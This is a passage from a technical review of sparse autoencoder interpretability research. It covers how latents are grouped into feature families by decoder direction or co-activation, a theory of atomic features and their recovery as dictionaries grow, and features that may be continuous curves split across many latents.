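The number of active latents, $k$, quadrupled while the dictionary tripled, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and sparsity. From 3,072 to 6,144 latents, $k$ doubled along with the dictionary, so the average latent fired on one abstract in 192 at both sizes. In the largest dictionary it fired on one in 144, which makes latents more likely to co-occur by chance.

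The families also became less distinct as their number increased to 540. In the two smaller machine-learning dictionaries, latents in the same family fired together seven or eight times as often as latents in different families, but in the largest the ratio was only 1.8. The hierarchy that was supposed to define the families nearly disappeared. In the smallest dictionary, children fired with their parent 2.4 times as often as with one another, compared with only 1.2 times in the largest.

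Most latents are in no clean family. If each of these counts as its own unit, the exponent is about 1.1 for astronomy and 0.8 for machine learning, so astronomy has faster growth in units despite its slower growth in families. Some of these latents may be fragments that the interpretability filter removed. The filter tests each latent on six abstracts and allows at most one mistake, so which latents pass depends partly on luck. Labels also predicted activations less well in the larger dictionaries, so the filter affects the three dictionary sizes unequally.

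### Grouping by direction

Latents can also be grouped by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, the measure stitching uses to match latents between two SAEs. This requires only the SAE's weights, not text. The simplest method, which statisticians call single linkage, links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a family. The swaps between dictionaries described earlier were grouped the same way. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used single linkage on a published SAE for Mistral-7B, an open language model, with a threshold of 0.5.

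Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a series of close neighbours joins latents that have little in common. For example, if four directions lie in a plane at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.77. A threshold of 0.7 therefore puts all four in one group, although the first and last have a similarity of −0.5.

Hierarchical clustering gives more control. It starts with every latent on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, which produces a tree that the researcher can cut at any level. Complete linkage defines the similarity of two groups as that of their least similar members. In this example, a cut at 0.7 gives the same two pairs under complete and average linkage. At a cut of 0.8, all four directions stay separate under any of these rules. The same latents therefore form one, two or four groups, depending on the rule and the threshold.

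Chaining can also make the number of groups fall as a dictionary grows. If we add three directions at 20, 60 and 100 degrees, neighbours are only 20 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.94. Single linkage at a threshold of 0.8 gave four groups for the original four latents, but now gives one group for all seven.

In real dictionaries, however, related latents can be less similar when the dictionary is larger. Peng and colleagues selected the latents that best matched 23 one- and two-letter prefixes starting with "a", such as "ac" and "ak". The median similarity between these sibling latents was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.01 in one of 131,072, although the number of active latents also doubled, from 64 to 128. Both medians are far below common thresholds, so a typical pair of these siblings would stay separate at either size. If siblings in general move apart as the dictionary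 grows, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of them.

Some methods require the number of groups in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts decoder directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, using 512 groups in one run and 768 in another. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of finding candidate groups for closer study, but it makes the number of groups a setting, like the size of a prefix or a meta-SAE.

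Even a well-chosen group of latents may span more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* took clusters of more than three latents and measured how many dimensions were needed to capture 80% of the variation in their directions. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, where the researchers used a different clustering method. The latents in a cluster therefore overlap, but they are not copies of one direction. Some groups may be single continuous features, with each latent covering only part of the feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this possibility.

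### Grouping by co-activation

O'Neill and colleagues' method belongs to a second group, which links latents that fire on the same inputs. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They ran short prompts, such as a question about China's capital, and kept the five most active latents on each token. They linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. Then they removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and took the connected groups that remained.

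Some of these groups clearly affect the model. When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for one country and amplified the group for another, the model answered questions about the first country with facts about the second 96% of the time. A group can also span many layers, which avoids some of the double counting that the Gemma Scope 2 team encountered when it combined layers.

But these groups come from particular prompts, so they don't give a count for the whole model. A prompt contains few tokens, and two latents that fire only on the word "China" in that prompt will be almost perfectly correlated there, whatever they respond to in other texts. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents whose published descriptions mention Scotland, though the descriptions were often unreliable.

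Community detection is less vulnerable to chaining, because it looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. Researchers often score a grouping by its modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{s_i s_j}{2W}\right)\delta_{ij}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between latents $i$ and $j$, $s_i$ is the total weight of latent $i$'s links, and $W$ is the total weight of all links. The factor $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two latents are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The Louvain and Leiden algorithms search for groupings with a high score.

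In an early application, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) grouped latents from different layers using several similarity measures. One of the resulting communities contained 11 latents related to the programming language C++. Another contained 24 latents for two unrelated names, Allen and Adams. Counting each community as one feature would be correct for C++ but would merge the separate features for Allen and Adams.

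The resolution $\gamma$ controls how finely the method divides the latents. *ISBC* (2026) clusters the bits of short binary codes for text, which poses the same problem as clustering SAE latents. Raising the resolution from 1 to 8 increased the number of groups from 13 to 24, counting single bits as groups. *ISBC* uses a resolution of 1 for its main results, which is a common default, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

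### Latents that meet one criterion and fail the other

Grouping by direction and grouping by co-activation can give very different families. Two latents might have the same decoder direction but never fire together, because one fires on half of the relevant inputs and the other on the rest. Two latents with perpendicular directions might always fire together at the same relative strength. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that both extremes are possible even when the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that cosine similarity doesn't test whether two latents are active on the same tokens.

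In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) took pairs of latents from trained SAEs, each pair with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, and compared the tokens on which the two latents fired. In an average SAE, 30% of these pairs fired on nearly the same tokens, and in 15% one latent's tokens lay mostly within the other's. Another 22% fired on largely separate tokens, and the other 33% overlapped in part. Grouping by decoder similarity with a threshold of 0.7 would group all of these pairs, while grouping by co-activation would miss at least the 22% that fired on largely separate tokens.

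Some of those separate pairs are clearly siblings. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one latent fired on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder similarity was 0.76, and they never fired on the same token. In another SAE for the same model, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". These two latents had a decoder similarity of 0.74 and fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens that activated either one.

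Zhang and Wang added the directions of this second pair of latents to the model's activations, one at a time, at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions made the model more likely to continue with the word "aim", by similar amounts. They use the term feature sharding for cases where several latents write nearly the same direction in different contexts. The pair should count as one feature if a feature is only a direction, and as two if the context is also part of the feature.

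It is uncertain how many of the separate pairs are true siblings. Zhang and Wang showed GPT-5.6 Sol example texts for the latents in each pair and asked whether the two represented distinct subclasses of a common parent. The model consistently answered that they did for 16% of the pairs, compared with 3% of pairs with dissimilar directions. But in both groups, it couldn't judge more than half of the pairs. Pairs with similar directions were concentrated among the latents that contribute most to reconstructions, so merging by direction would affect the most heavily used part of the dictionary most.

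Co-activation has a weakness of its own when a latent splits into many pieces. Suvorikova and colleagues define activation similarity as

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}},$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. In their model of a split, a broad latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrow ones in another. Each narrow latent fires on its own part of the inputs, with the same strength as the broad one. If a fragment accounts for a share $r$ of the broad latent's total squared activation, its similarity to the broad latent is $\sqrt{r}$. The fragments have a similarity of 0 to one another.

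The same formula applies within one dictionary if the broad latent remains as a parent. Each fragment's similarity to the parent is 0.50 with four equal fragments and 0.20 with 25. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would keep the family of four together but break up the family of 25, so finer splitting would raise the count. Dividing by the rarer latent's frequency, as in the invented galaxy example, avoids this problem because a child that always fires with its parent gets a value of 1, however rare it is.

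Comparing latents by their effects on the model's output doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the model's response is approximately linear, the similarity of two latents' effects across inputs can't exceed their activation similarity. Siblings that never fire together therefore score 0. Zhang and Wang found similar effects for "the" and the possessives because they added both directions in the same contexts, where neither latent would naturally fire.

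Whether co-activation or decoder similarity reveals a parent-child link depends on absorption. Suppose a parent and its child have perpendicular true directions, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. If the SAE represents them correctly, the two latents fire together whenever the child is present, but their decoder similarity is 0, so only co-activation reveals the link. If the child latent absorbs the parent, it points along $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ and the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present. Their decoder similarity is then 0.71, but they never fire together, so only decoder similarity reveals the link. Two children that both absorb the parent have a similarity of 0.50 if their own directions are perpendicular, so a threshold of 0.7 would join each of them to the parent but not directly to each other. If the SAE has no separate parent latent, the siblings stay unconnected.

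Linking latents that meet either criterion would bring in the false links from both. Co-activation links latents that share a topic, such as galaxies and dark matter, and direction may link latents that share a component that matters little to their meaning. Requiring both criteria would remove many of these false links, but it would also separate siblings such as "they" and "he". Comparing the words that tend to occur near each latent's activations might help in some cases. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) did this in GPT-2 and found groups for punctuation, scripts and code templates that clustering by direction did not recover.

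### Thresholds that change with dictionary size

To measure a growth exponent, a researcher has to apply the same grouping rule to dictionaries of different sizes, but it isn't obvious what counts as the same rule. A fixed cosine threshold becomes stricter if siblings move apart as the dictionary grows. Linking the most similar pairs, up to a fixed percentage of all pairs, has the opposite problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size. Keeping the top 1% gives each latent about 164 links on average in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 655 in one of 65,536. The extra links could join groups that were separate in the smaller dictionary.

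Modularity also depends on the size of the graph, even at a fixed resolution. Merging two groups raises the score if the weight of the links between them exceeds $\gamma S_a S_b / 2W$, where $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the total link weights of their members. Suppose two groups each have a total of 200 and share a single link of weight 1, with $\gamma = 1$. In a graph with 10,000 links of weight 1, the threshold is 2, so the groups stay separate. In a graph with 40,000 such links, the threshold is 0.5, so merging the same two groups raises the score. Network scientists call this the resolution limit. It could make the family count grow more slowly than the true number of families, so the measured exponent would be too low.

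A non-exhaustive search found no study that plots the number of families against dictionary size with sparsity held fixed. The closest is a project from a 2024 summer research programme. In it, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by co-activation in seven SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 49,152 latents. They measured the overlap between two latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. At each size they removed weak links between latents until the largest connected group had at most 200.

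The groups became smaller and fewer as the dictionary grew, which is the opposite of what the estimates for the abstracts suggest. Clarke and colleagues find this encouraging because it implies that latents in large SAEs can mostly be interpreted one at a time. It is less encouraging for counting families, because most latents belonged to no group, and the share in groups fell as the dictionary grew, then levelled off. If lone latents count as families of one, the number of families therefore grows about as fast as the dictionary, with an exponent close to 1.

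Clarke and colleagues' choice of similarity measure partly explains the difference. In the galaxy example, "spiral galaxies" fires with "galaxies" on 95% of its abstracts, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.19 because the parent also fires on many other abstracts. Clarke and colleagues chose their measure partly to discount such cases. Their groups therefore tend to contain latents that fire about equally often, and many of the groups have no parent latent. One group contains latents for "some of" and "all of", which fire together on phrases like "many of". Another contains latents for different meanings of "how", several of which fire when the meaning is unclear.

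The design also leaves the effect of dictionary size uncertain. The link threshold was reset for each SAE to satisfy the limit of 200, so SAEs of different sizes were grouped using different thresholds. The number of active latents per token also rose with size before levelling off at around 30. The published results don't rule out that a different threshold rule would reverse the trend.

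## The case that larger ordinary dictionaries recover stable units

Nested training, explicit trees and grouping are all meant to fix dictionaries that split features into pieces. In an October 2026 preprint, Peng and colleagues argue that much of this may be unnecessary. They predict that an ordinary SAE will contain both broad features and their narrower versions if it is large enough and enough of its latents can be active at once. Splitting would then be a problem of middle-sized dictionaries, and further scaling would fix it.

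### Atoms and the recovery condition

The theory assumes that a model builds every activation vector from a fixed stock of $M$ features, called atoms, and that at most $K$ of them are present on any one input:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, and $z_i$ is its nonnegative strength. There are far more atoms than dimensions, so the directions overlap, but no combination of up to $2K$ of them may come close to cancelling out. Otherwise two different sets of atoms could produce almost the same vector, and we couldn't tell which atoms were present.

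The first theorem shows that such a decomposition is hard to replace. Suppose the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms at freely varying strengths. Then no other dictionary with well-spread directions can reproduce the vectors exactly using fewer than $K$ active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active ones on some inputs. The theorem defines "atom" precisely but doesn't show that any real model has atoms. Peng and colleagues remark that a conclusion this strong could even count as evidence against the assumption.

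A real SAE probably has fewer latents than there are atoms, and it only approximates its inputs. The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

$T(m)$ is the total frequency of the atoms beyond the $m$-th, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that one latent points almost exactly along $\mathbf{a}_i$ and fires on almost the same inputs as that atom. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so rarer atoms start to meet the condition, and any atom guaranteed to be recovered in a small dictionary is also guaranteed in every larger one.

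To explain the idea, Peng and colleagues imagine a person who must describe daily life with a very small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and a word that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful, as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

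The guarantee is weak. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$. The condition becomes $i^{-\alpha} \ge c\,m^{1-\alpha}$ for some constant $c$, so the number of guaranteed atoms is of order $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 2$, this is $\sqrt{m}$ up to an unknown constant factor, where $\sqrt{m}$ is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072.

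SAEs do much better in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated artificial vectors, each containing eight of 4,096 atoms, and trained SAEs of several sizes on them with the correct number of active latents. With $\alpha = 1.6$, about 94% to 96% of the latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger dictionary.

### What the theorems assume

The recovery principle requires that no atom's presence guarantees another's, and that the strengths of the atoms on an input vary over their whole range. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and the SAE must use $K$ active latents, but $K$ is unknown for real models.

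The theorem also assumes that the dictionary's directions are well spread, in the same sense as the atoms'. Such a dictionary can't contain "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because the third direction is the sum of the other two. With two atoms per input, it also can't contain all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, because "blue square" minus "blue circle" minus "red square" plus "red circle" is zero. Leask and colleagues used this nine-latent dictionary to explain composition. Ordinary SAE training doesn't rule out such a dictionary, so the theorem doesn't show whether real SAEs avoid composition.

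The third theorem deals with hierarchies, where a child never occurs without its parent. It covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child present whenever the parent is. An SAE has to spend three latents on each family, so $T(m)$ becomes the total frequency of the families beyond the first $m/3$. The theorem guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but it doesn't guarantee their directions, for a reason that a simple identity makes clear:

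$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\mathbf{a}_p).$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the right-hand side gives the same vector with the same two latents active, but the child's direction is now rotated away from the parent's. If the true directions are perpendicular and $\lambda$ is above about 1.02, the new child direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the old one. Two dictionaries could therefore both find the child, but comparing their directions would miss the match.

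Chanin and colleagues studied the identity because a negative $\lambda$ produces absorption. At $\lambda = -1$, the child latent points along $\mathbf{a}_c + \mathbf{a}_p$ and the parent latent's activation is $z_p - z_c$, which is zero whenever parent and child are equally strong. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent, in which case the parent latent would need a negative activation. If the children in a real model are never stronger than their parents, the theorem doesn't apply.

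Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion, that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, based on the condition that rules out pairs like "dog" and "labrador". But the two results concern different objectives. Dorrell studies the L1 penalty, which favours blended latents. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues instead limit how many latents can be active, and using a second latent adds no penalty until that limit is reached. Parents might therefore return in large dictionaries with such a limit and stay missing in those with an L1 penalty. Lowering the L1 penalty wouldn't necessarily bring them back, since its size doesn't appear in Dorrell's condition.

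### Matches across nine sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million questions, answers and passages, and trained SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. The four smallest SAEs had 32 active latents, the next three had 64, and the two largest had 128.

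Each comparison of two dictionaries paired their latents one to one, making as many pairs as possible with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent is a persistent feature if it has a partner in every larger dictionary. Several sets of pairs can be equally large, so which latents count as persistent depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

| Latents in the smaller dictionary | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
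|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

At 4,096 latents, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents have a match when compared by activation (a correlation of at least 0.7) instead of direction. If latents usually split, we would expect far fewer matches. The shares are lower at 32,768 latents, but two Gemini dictionaries of that size with different random seeds matched on only 54.5% of their latents, so the lower shares don't necessarily indicate more splitting.

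Persistent latents also tend to fire more often than non-persistent ones, as the theory predicts. At the three dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, the persistent latent fired more often in roughly 80% to 92% of random pairs of one persistent and one non-persistent latent. The association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose for this purpose. If a latent in the small dictionary is an equal blend of two perpendicular atoms, its similarity to each is about 0.71, so it just passes as a match for either one. A latent that splits can also count as persistent if one of the latents it splits into is similar enough to the original. Peng and colleagues address this second problem with a stricter test that rejects any pair in which either latent has another possible partner.

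The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Across five collections of text, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections had some texts in common, so the upper end of the dictionaries' range is probably too high.

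### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every input contains "pet" and either "cat" or "dog". If the directions are perpendicular, the strengths are all 1 and the two animals are equally common, the best dictionaries are as follows (directions before scaling to unit length).

| Latents available | Directions learned | Does one latent fire on all pets? | Average squared error |
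|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat, and pet + dog | No | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | Yes | 0 |

In a dictionary with one latent, that latent fires on every pet. With two latents, each animal gets its own and neither fires on pets in general, which is feature splitting. With three, the general pet latent returns. Peng and colleagues call the blended directions molecules, and they call the general latent's disappearance at middle dictionary sizes mesoscale feature splitting.

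In this example, though, a third latent improves neither reconstruction nor sparsity, because two latents already reconstruct every input perfectly with only one active at a time. The parent latent becomes useful when the strengths vary. If "pet" and "cat" have independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single latent pointing along pet + cat leaves an average squared error of 1/12, an eighth of the total, while separate latents leave none. But separate latents must both be active at once to do this, so an SAE that can use only one latent per family will keep the blends however large it becomes.

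The Gemini dictionaries show the pattern for words that start with "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fires, at three dictionary sizes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, the general latent no longer fires on most of those words, and separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on them instead. At 131,072, the narrow latents are still there, but the general one fires on nearly all the words again.

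Direction matching would miss this case. The direction of the "a" latent in the dictionary of size 2,048 is about 0.92 times that of the "a" latent in the dictionary of size 131,072, plus small contributions from other latents, so the two would easily count as a match. A latent can therefore keep nearly the same direction across dictionary sizes yet fail to fire on most of the inputs it should fire on, so the activation figures are better evidence about splitting.

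Dictionary size may have little to do with why the parent returns. The 2,048-latent dictionary had 32 active latents per text, and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This supports their view that splitting is avoidable, but it weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries reverse it.

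Changing the number of active units doesn't always help. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests dictionaries made of blocks of latents on artificial data with 128 known features, four present at a time. Some features split across several blocks even when the features were independent. The number of blocks (128, 256 or 512) made no difference, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight left every feature split. These features span several dimensions, so the atomic theory doesn't directly cover them.

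Peng and colleagues also looked for latents that detect the parent and child categories in three known hierarchies: one- and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and biological groups from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some improvement was expected because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. No dictionary detected continents reliably until the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name.

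Finally, they searched the largest Gemini dictionary for parent-child pairs without a list of categories. A parent had to be active on at least 70% of the child's texts, by a cautious estimate, and at least five times as often on those texts as on texts in general. The child could be active on no more than half of the parent's texts. After they removed links that skipped a generation, 114,762 pairs remained. Some formed chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

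This is strong evidence that broad and narrow latents can coexist in an ordinary SAE. However, 70% is well below the near-perfect coverage that explicit trees require, and the search sets no condition on reconstruction. The food hierarchy includes a latent for the standard notice about Percent Daily Values, which is related to food but isn't a kind of food.

### Which latents are the mixtures

Leask and colleagues read the latents of large SAEs, such as the one for Einstein, as mixtures of the directions found in small ones. Peng and colleagues instead read the latents of small SAEs as mixtures of the directions found in large ones. Their example is a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They rebuilt its direction by adding directions from the 131,072-latent dictionary one at a time, and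 needed 17 to account for about 95% of its squared length. The largest contribution came from a latent for the word "transform" (0.68), followed by latents for the franchise (0.20), for change (0.17) and for electrical transformers (0.16).

The fit is too good to be chance. By a rough estimate, 17 directions chosen the same way from 131,072 random ones would account for only about an eighth of the squared length. But the fit doesn't show which dictionary contains the mixtures, because the method assumes that the large dictionary's latents are the basic units. The meta-SAE makes the same assumption about its own components. If two sets of directions overlap, the directions in each can often be built from those in the other.

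Both readings could also be right about different dictionaries. In the pet example, a meta-SAE trained on the two-latent solution could find a shared "pet" component, and the single latent of the smallest dictionary has a similarity of 0.82 with "pet". The atomic theory would therefore predict that the meta-latents of a middle-sized dictionary resemble the latents of a small SAE. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier account of the meta-SAE work, took the high similarity among split latents as a sign that they aren't atomic. Peng and colleagues agree that such latents are mixtures but expect the similarity to decrease in larger dictionaries, as it did for their "a" prefixes. They suspect that too few latents were active at once even in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had up to 34 million latents.

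This defence makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a dictionary with decomposable latents had too few active latents. A fair test needs a way to choose the number of active latents before looking at the result.

One such test would train meta-SAEs on dictionaries of increasing size, all with plenty of active latents. If large dictionaries contain atoms, their directions should share less structure as size grows, and the variance explained by a quarter-size meta-SAE should fall towards the 25% it could explain by copying a quarter of the directions. If they contain mixtures, the explained variance should stay high. In the closest existing results, from Bussmann and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, it rose with dictionary size to 55%. That favours Leask and colleagues' reading that large dictionaries contain mixtures, but the dictionaries tested had only about 22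 to 32 active latents per token.

The order in which features appear would also test the recovery principle, which predicts that extra latents go to the next most common atoms. Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024) that the L1 penalty makes latents represent common combinations of features, and that some rarer features may be missed as a result. A large dictionary with many latents for common combinations, but none for simple features of similar frequency, would support Till's argument.

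A third kind of evidence is how the model uses a direction. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* distinguishes features that memorise particular inputs, features that sort inputs into cases, and the primitives that a network actually computes with. If later layers respond separately to the "German" and "scientist" parts of the Einstein direction, then the direction is a mixture as far as the computation is concerned. Chanin and colleagues ran a small version of this test on the latent for "short" and found that its effect on spelling came from its "starts with S" component.

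### From embeddings to language models

Peng and colleagues can't run this last test in the same way on their own dictionaries, because an embedding is its model's final output and no later layer uses it. A residual-stream vector, by contrast, belongs to one token and has to carry whatever information later layers use. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a separate theory of atoms on the internal representations of language models, and its results for SAE features are less encouraging. The features scored 68.2% on the paper's measure of stability but explained only 48.8% of the variance in the representations. Individual neurons explained all of the variance but scored only 0.5% on stability. The paper concludes that neither SAE features nor neurons qualify as ideal atoms.

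The threshold also matters more in some comparisons than in others. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work by Peng and colleagues, predicts that different embedding models will share features, but the theory doesn't specify how correlated two latents must be to count as shared. In the newer version, about 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary had a partner in the Nemotron one at an activation correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) did at 0.5.

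The preprint is new, and a non-exhaustive search found no published reply. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, then reviewed the proofs and formally verified them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This verifies the mathematics but not the assumption that real models have atoms.

### Counting persistent features

The number of persistent features keeps growing with dictionary size. The growth exponent is 1.10 for Gemini and 1.15 for Nemotron from 512 to 4,096 latents, and 0.81 and 0.72 from 4,096 to 32,768. When all the smaller dictionaries have 128 active latents, the exponents for the second range are about 0.8. All these exponents are biased upward because a larger dictionary has fewer dictionaries above it to match, so its features count as persistent more easily. Matching every dictionary against only the two largest would remove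 that bias.

Growth in the feature count is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that old features remain as new ones appear. The count should level off once the dictionary has room for all $M$ atoms, but there is no sign of this by 32,768 latents. Persistence is therefore a stable test of whether a particular feature is real, but it does not yet give a stable count of features.

The recovery principle suggests that the number of atoms above a fixed frequency, such as one text in 10,000, could be a stable count, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. Once $C\,T(m)$ falls below the chosen frequency, the SAE should recover every atom above it, and further growth should add only rarer ones, giving the count an exponent of 0. Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs had a similar number of common latents and a longer tail of rare ones. When they grouped the embeddings into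 clusters instead, all the clusters shrank as their number increased. The SAE comparison is only descriptive, however, because the activation threshold for firing differed between dictionaries and the constant $C$ is unknown.

If the theory is right, families aren't needed to correct for splitting. A large dictionary would have one latent for base64 and others for its letters, digits and hidden text, and each would be a separate feature. Much of what looked like splitting would count as discovery, since the narrower latents capture distinctions that the broad one didn't. Grouping would still help with other questions, such as how many broad topics a model represents, but topics can't be counted directly from the 114,762 links because a latent can have several parents.

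A frequency cut-off would be awkward for an auditor because it might exclude most latents related to deception. A collection with more deception in it would bring them above the cut-off, but the count would then depend on that collection as well as the model.

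## Whether some families are continuous features cut into pieces

Some feature families may be single continuous features that an SAE has divided into pieces. A model might represent dates or colours as points along a curve or surface, with similar values close together. An SAE can only add up directions, so it might cover the curve or surface with many latents that each respond to one part of it. These latents would look like a family of related features, but the SAE would have created the boundaries between them. This possibility conflicts with the atomic theory, which treats every feature as a single direction, and with the methods for nesting, linking and grouping latents, which mostly assume that a family consists of separate features.

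### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature can take any value around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE uses one latent at a time to represent it. With $n$ equally spaced directions, no point is more than $180/n$ degrees from the nearest one. A point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest direction leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$, so the average error over the circle is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

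| Latents on the circle | Largest angle to the nearest direction | Average squared error | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.182 | 0 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 11.3° | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 5.6° | 0.003 | 0.98 |

Each doubling of the number of latents halves the largest angle and cuts the error to roughly a quarter. The error never reaches zero, so the number of latents has no natural limit, while the number of families stays at one.

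A grouping rule may not find that one family, though. With a threshold of 0.7, single linkage puts seven latents in seven separate families, because neighbours have a similarity of only 0.62, but it puts eight latents in one family. It joins the eight by chaining, which is a fault when it joins unrelated latents but helps here. Complete linkage at the same threshold would cut a finely covered circle into at least eight arcs.

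The calculation changes if two latents can be active at once, since three directions 120 degrees apart can then reconstruct every point exactly. Extra latents still reduce the L1 penalty, but only slightly. With exact reconstruction, the activations sum to 1.27 on average for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 16, and the sum can't fall below 1.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

The main early evidence for such features in language models comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog might never occur together. An irreducible feature can't be separated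 in either way, so splitting it into single directions would lose part of its structure.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for features that span several SAE latents. It clustered latents by decoder direction, using either single linkage or spectral clustering, which groups latents by the overall pattern of their similarities. It then reconstructed activations from only the latents in each cluster and examined their shape. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 clusters, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility, meaning how hard a feature is to split into simpler ones. The shapes were closer to cones than flat circles, because the points also varied in intensity.

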